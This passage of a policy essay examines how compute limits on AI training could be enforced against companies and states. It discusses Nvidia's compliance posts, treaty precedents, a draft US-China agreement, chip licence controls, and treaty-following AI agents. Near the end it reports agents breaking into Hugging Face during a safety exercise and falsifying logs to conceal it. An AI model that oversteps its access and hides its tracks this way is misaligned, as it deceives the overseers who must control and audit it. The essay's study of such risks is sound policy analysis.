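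Few executives are as hard to replace as Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993. S&P Global Ratings has warned that it may downgrade Nvidia, partly because the company has no clear line of succession. Jailing a sales manager or a research director would be less disruptive, so the government may be tempted to punish them instead of the people most responsible. A regulator could reduce this temptation by requiring a chip maker or frontier developer to show that it could keep operating under new management, much as American regulators already make the largest banks plan for their own orderly failure.

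### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia has started to assign the responsibility that lawmakers couldn't locate. On 17 November, while Huang was away, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. It has three directors, meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. On 30 November, in the announcement that also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers, Nvidia described three senior posts:

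- A new chief compliance officer will oversee all compliance, including export controls, and report to both the chief executive and the board.
- The chief security officer will now report directly to the chief executive.
- A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a national security team and also report to the chief executive.

The compliance officer's access to the board matters most. In the Super Micro case, company managers allegedly got the compliance staff's holds lifted. An officer who can go straight to the directors is harder to overrule, even for the chief executive. Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* quotes Adrian Balfour, a compliance adviser, who considers the dual reporting line normal. He adds that a company that looks politically protected has to show that its safeguards would work without that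 protection.

Nvidia can't yet show this. It chooses these officers, pays them and can abolish their posts, whereas the Commerce Department chose ZTE's compliance team. The announcement also doesn't make any of them personally liable. A duty like the one on British bank managers would have required Nvidia to tell the regulator in writing who was responsible for export compliance, so lawmakers would not have had to ask Huang and Teter. The regulator could then have asked whether that person took reasonable steps to find any missing chips.

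### Enforcers with less to lose

If one authority hesitates to punish a company, others may still pursue it. California's attorney general, who doesn't answer to the president, served Nvidia with an investigative subpoena on 19 November. Taiwan has charged a senior Nvidia manager, and Singapore can prosecute Megaspeed regardless of what the US government decides. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas about smuggling, some in recent weeks, although a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the company is not a target (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

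Each of these authorities has its own reasons for restraint. California collects income tax from Nvidia's employees, and Taiwan's economy relies on making Nvidia's chips. But they depend on the company in different ways and at different times, so one might punish it even if another holds back.

Congress can expose misconduct without having to convict anyone, which gives it more freedom than a prosecutor. Republicans and Democrats were equally harsh at the Senate hearing. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December.

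Political protection can also end when the administration changes. Prosecutors usually have five years to charge a federal crime, so if anyone at Nvidia had committed one in late 2025, the administration that takes office in January 2029 could still bring the case. A president can prevent this with a pardon, but he has to issue it openly, while a decision not to investigate may never become public.

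### Does an automatic chip control avoid the problem?

If a chip slows down when its operating licence expires, no attorney general has to decide whether its owner is too important to punish. This is an advantage over prosecution, but people still have to decide to require the control, and others can waive it.

Lobbying over whether to require it has already begun. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang had lobbied hard against the chip provisions in last year's defence bill and had won another year without new restrictions. Legislators usually listen to companies that are too valuable to punish when they write the rules. They do have one advantage at that stage, because they are choosing a rule for everyone and don't yet know who will break it. In 2018, by contrast, Trump knew which company would close and how many jobs would be lost.

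A government can waive a penalty even if chips enforce it. Suppose ZTE had depended on chips that needed operating licences, and the Commerce Department had refused to renew them. However reliably the chips enforced the penalty, the president could have ended it by ordering the department to renew the licences, just as he ordered it to help ZTE.

Still, officials can spare a company from prosecution simply by never opening a case, whereas an expiring licence lapses unless someone signs a renewal. Congress, the courts and the press can then ask who signed it and why. Hamilton wanted to force the states into the same kind of open resistance. But openness has limits as a safeguard. In the ZTE case, Trump announced his intervention publicly and got his way, even though 85 senators voted for a bill that would have reversed it.

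Chip controls could also make penalties less damaging to the government that imposes them. The order against ZTE stopped the whole company, whereas an authority using chip controls could halve the speed of one data centre for a month without affecting the developer's other customers. A government is more likely to carry out a penalty on that scale, and can increase it if the developer doesn't comply.

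However, these controls would make a government even more dependent on the chip maker. It would need Nvidia to build them, keep them secure and perhaps help to operate them. The courts can easily reach Nvidia, but if it delivered a weak control, the obvious penalty would be to stop it selling chips, and few governments would accept the consequences. Nvidia has a similar reason not to punish its customers, since one of them, Megaspeed, was worth billions of dollars in sales.

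A statute could make waivers harder to abuse by requiring the government to publish the name of each company it exempts and the reasons for each exemption, ending every waiver after 30 days, and requiring a vote in Congress to extend one. The most difficult requests would come from the government's own suppliers. If a control threatened to slow a model that the armed forces relied on, officials would want an exemption before the rule took effect, and the developers with the largest training runs would be the most likely to get one.

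## Does any target work when a state breaks the rule?

A government can break a compute rule itself, for example by training a forbidden model in a military data centre after signing a treaty against it. Exempting a favoured supplier leaves the rule in place for everyone else, but in this case the police, prosecutors and regulators who would normally enforce the rule work for the violator. Hamilton wrote about this situation, and threatening individuals helps much less here than within one country.

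### Governments that order, own or shelter the violator

If a government orders an unlawful training run, it has no reason to prosecute the engineers who carry it out, and it can change its own law to make the run legal. If the government owns the developer, a fine only moves money from one public account to another. A private developer may also escape punishment if the government finds its work useful and refuses to extradite its staff.

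Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for about five years but never let foreign investigators question him in person.

Outside pressure sometimes makes a state hand over suspects. Libya at first refused to surrender two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, and it surrendered the men in 1999. A Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one and acquitted the other. The sanctions took seven years to work, even though Libya was much weaker than the states that lead in AI.

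### Treaties that require national criminal laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tries to hold individuals liable through their own governments. Article VII requires each member to pass criminal laws against anyone on its territory who does what the treaty forbids, and to apply those laws to its citizens abroad. The United States passed its law in 1998. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent for the laws an AI treaty would need.

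Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention leads to a penalty only if a national legislature, a prosecutor and a court all act. That works against a private criminal whom the government also wants to stop. It failed in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, but Article VII left it to the Syrian government to prosecute the pilots it had sent. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild form of outcasting.

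French judges issued a warrant for President Bashar al-Assad in 2023 over the sarin attack. France's highest court annulled it in 2025 because he was in office when the judges issued it. By then Assad had lost power and fled to Moscow, so judges could issue a new warrant, but Russia would have to hand him over.

Foreign courts have had more success with a state's suppliers. In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of a chemical used to make mustard gas. He lived in Baghdad until the American invasion of 2003, then returned to the Netherlands, where a court sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. Someone who smuggles chips to a government project could be safe only as long as he stays in that country and its government lasts.

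### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear facilities. He wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for acts such as possessing an illegal bomb, and he pointed to the Nuremberg trials, then under way, as a model for punishing individuals. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a penalty.

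Without a veto, the other powers could have lawfully condemned a Soviet bomb project. But to punish the scientists, they would have had to arrest them on Soviet territory, which would have meant war. The Soviet Union instead proposed that every state ban the weapons and pass its own laws against violators, which would have left Soviet courts to judge Soviet scientists. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention later required similar national laws.

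The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council. As a result, nobody knows whether the penalties would have deterred anyone. The Soviet Union also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to the penalties, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working.

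### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute of 1998 created a court that can try individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The court has no police, so it relies on governments to make arrests. In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. Mongolia, a member of the court, welcomed him on a state visit in September 2024 and did not arrest him. The Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, but only after he had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor.

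Training an AI model is not a crime under the International Criminal Court's statute. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. But the United States and China have not joined the court, so it usually could not prosecute their citizens for work done at home. A warrant could still stop a researcher from travelling to member countries such as Britain and Japan, which might deter some people from joining a state project.

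### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft goes well beyond current threshold laws and would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. By their figures, DeepSeek's V3 model used about three times the proposed limit. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing, at the data centre, before training began. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

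The draft would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a single undeclared cluster would be nearly useless for breaking the ban. But 50 such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

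An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), likewise borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The newer draft is detailed enough to show whom each part acts on:

| Clause | Acts on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Governments, and developers through national law | National authorities, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
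| Register of chips within 120 days, updated every 90 days | Governments, and chip owners through national law | National authorities; an international technical body checks their work |
| Monitoring of chip factories; sales to non-members normally refused | Chip makers | The makers' governments and the technical body |
| Remote shutdown | Chips | The United States and China together |
| Penalties for forbidden research | Researchers and their organisations | An agency in their own country |
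| Challenge inspections of suspected sites | The government that controls the site | The United States and China must both agree; the host then has 24 hours to give access |
| Sanctions and visa bans | States, companies and people | Other governments |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Chips and data centres | Any member willing to do it |

The research penalties come closest to Hamilton's remedy, and they might work well against a rogue company. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for a government to track many of them. But the researcher's own government imposes the penalty, so these clauses have the same weakness as Article VII when that government breaks the rule.

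Inspections have a similar problem. The draft's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections harder to block, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

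Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and sharing everything the technical body learns with both. A country that refused an inspection would then be resisting openly, and its rival would already be suspicious. They also want members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could help where a government would otherwise punish anyone who reported it.

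If the evidence is credible, any member may take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. The draft treats sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. Those earlier measures might be enough against a small country. Against China or the United States, the choice is close to Hamilton's original one between war and neglect, except that both sides have nuclear weapons.

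Scher and colleagues would reply that no one would win a race to superintelligence, so a government that understood the danger would want to comply. The disagreement is partly about what leaders believe. If both governments think superintelligence would kill everyone, the agreement needs inspections mostly for reassurance. If one of them thinks it could control such a system, the gain from cheating could outweigh any penalty the other would dare impose. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

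### The "pause button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on preventing a run. Their 2025 design would combine FLOP caps and licences built into chips with a worldwide registry, quotas on chip production and identity checks on people who buy computing power. Authorities would also fine data centres and seize illegal chips after a violation. An expert panel would revise the training limit as algorithms improved, using tests of what models could do with less compute.

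Most of these measures act on owners and data centres, so they require the cooperation of whichever government controls the territory. A foreign regulator can't seize chips from a data centre guarded by the local army. Production quotas are more promising against a state because they act on the manufacturer, which may be in another country. They can keep a government from acquiring the chips if it can't make its own.

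### Chips that need several states' signatures

The remote shutdown in Scher and colleagues' draft requires American and Chinese agreement, so neither country could use it against the other. If every chip instead needed an operating licence that both governments had to renew each month, either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. That refusal would impose a penalty, unlike a Security Council veto, which protects a permanent member from one.

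The best argument for chip controls between states is that nobody would have to vote for sanctions or send soldiers to enforce the rule. A great power would be reluctant to accept them for the same reason, since an American or Chinese president could use them to slow down the other country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute.

Bringing in more states reduces this danger but weakens the penalty. If a licence needs signatures from *k* out of *n* states, the number of refusals that will stop the chips is:

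*n* − *k* + 1

If three of five signatures are required, stopping the chips takes three refusals, so a violator with two allies can keep its chips running. If four are required, two refusals are enough, so the violator needs three allies, but any two hostile states can shut down an innocent state's chips. Changing the number of signers or required signatures cannot remove both problems.

All this assumes the controls work against a government with its own chip laboratories. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay in the data centres at first. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal controls that could resist a state trying to cheat in secret, plus the time to replace or refit the chips.

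### Inspecting each other's chips

A government that accepts foreign-made chips with licence controls will want to know that they contain nothing else. An open design such as FlexHEG would help, but engineers from both sides would also have to check that the factory had followed the plans. They could examine a random sample of finished chips layer by layer. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden change, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

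Recognising the change would be harder, because an H100 has about 80 billion transistors. The inspection would also expose the maker's trade secrets to a rival. The factories' location is another difficulty, since TSMC is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections under an agreement that includes the United States.

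China is already suspicious of much weaker controls. In December 2025, TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors that give Americans access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied this, and the location software it was developing at the time was optional.

The regulator's questions are not evidence that a backdoor exists, and China has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. But a buyer has little reason to trust the seller's assurance that there is no backdoor, especially when American legislators want to track the chips. An operating licence would be harder for China to accept than a location check, because it would openly give foreigners the power that China says it fears. The obvious way for China to avoid this is to make its own chips.

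### How long denying chips would work

Refusing to sell chips to a state that breaks a treaty is another form of outcasting, and it could be a severe penalty for most countries. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. If the United States and China acted together, few other countries could replace the chips they were denied.

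Denial is much less effective against China itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build up its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, so I would treat his estimate with some caution. Orders could also have been low because Chinese officials discouraged buyers.

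Even if he is right about the technology, inferior chips can break a compute cap if there are enough of them. If each of Huawei's 572,000 AI processors from the first half of 2026 did only a third of an H100's work, together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. In practice, engineers would struggle to make that many processors work on one run, but a modest cluster of about 1,000 of these processors could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in three months.

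Denial can therefore preserve a lead for a long time, but it soon stops enforcing a fixed cap. A country that wants a million H100-equivalents a year, makes 200,000 itself and doubles its output annually will be able to make the full million after a little over two years. If its rivals' production also doubles every year, it will still be as far behind them as before.

India's nuclear programme had a similar history. After India's first test in 1974, the main suppliers restricted nuclear trade with it. India continued its weapons programme and tested again in 1998. In 2008, the suppliers exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership. The restrictions had hampered India's civilian reactors without ending its weapons programme.

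Denying a state the machines that make chips should work for longer, since a country that can't make advanced chips has to keep buying them. Scher and colleagues' draft is stricter about these machines for that reason, and would require American and Chinese approval even for transfers between members, in case the buyer built up its factories and then left the agreement. But China already makes AI chips, so denying it the machines would slow the growth of its chip output more than it would reduce current output. China could also sell chips to other countries that the United States had cut off, which would weaken the penalty everywhere.

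### AI agents that obey treaties

A more speculative proposal is to design governments' AI systems to comply with the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) that would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. Either the agents would apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or each treaty would have special rules and a body to settle disputes.

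States in a compute treaty might use treaty-following agents in government data centres. An agent that scheduled training jobs would refuse to start one above the limit. Officials would then have to overrule or replace it, which is more conspicuous than quietly letting a run go ahead. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that such agents could also reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, since each state would have some assurance about how the other's agents behave.

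The government controls the agent, so it could probably remove a treaty restriction or have a person start the training run instead. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Other countries would need proof that the approved agent was still running and that no other agent was running on hidden chips. That proof requires trustworthy chips and a reliable register, so the proposal can supplement those controls but not replace them.

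Current agents also don't reliably obey their own developers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that its framework depends on first solving technical, legal and political problems.

### Where the US–China talks stand

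The United States and China are discussing measures much more limited than a compute treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account also mentions a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Earlier that month, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

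Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, and that their aims included sharing good practice for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate November round. On the day of the meeting, the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

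The promise about military decisions is a rule each government has set for itself, with no announced inspections or penalties. It may still hold, because neither side wants a machine to start a war. A limit on training would be harder to keep on the same terms, since each government wants to lead in AI. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

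The incident channel could still lead to something useful for compute rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Each government would therefore depend on accurate reports from its own companies. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, AI chips and export controls are among the main unresolved disputes, and the two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.
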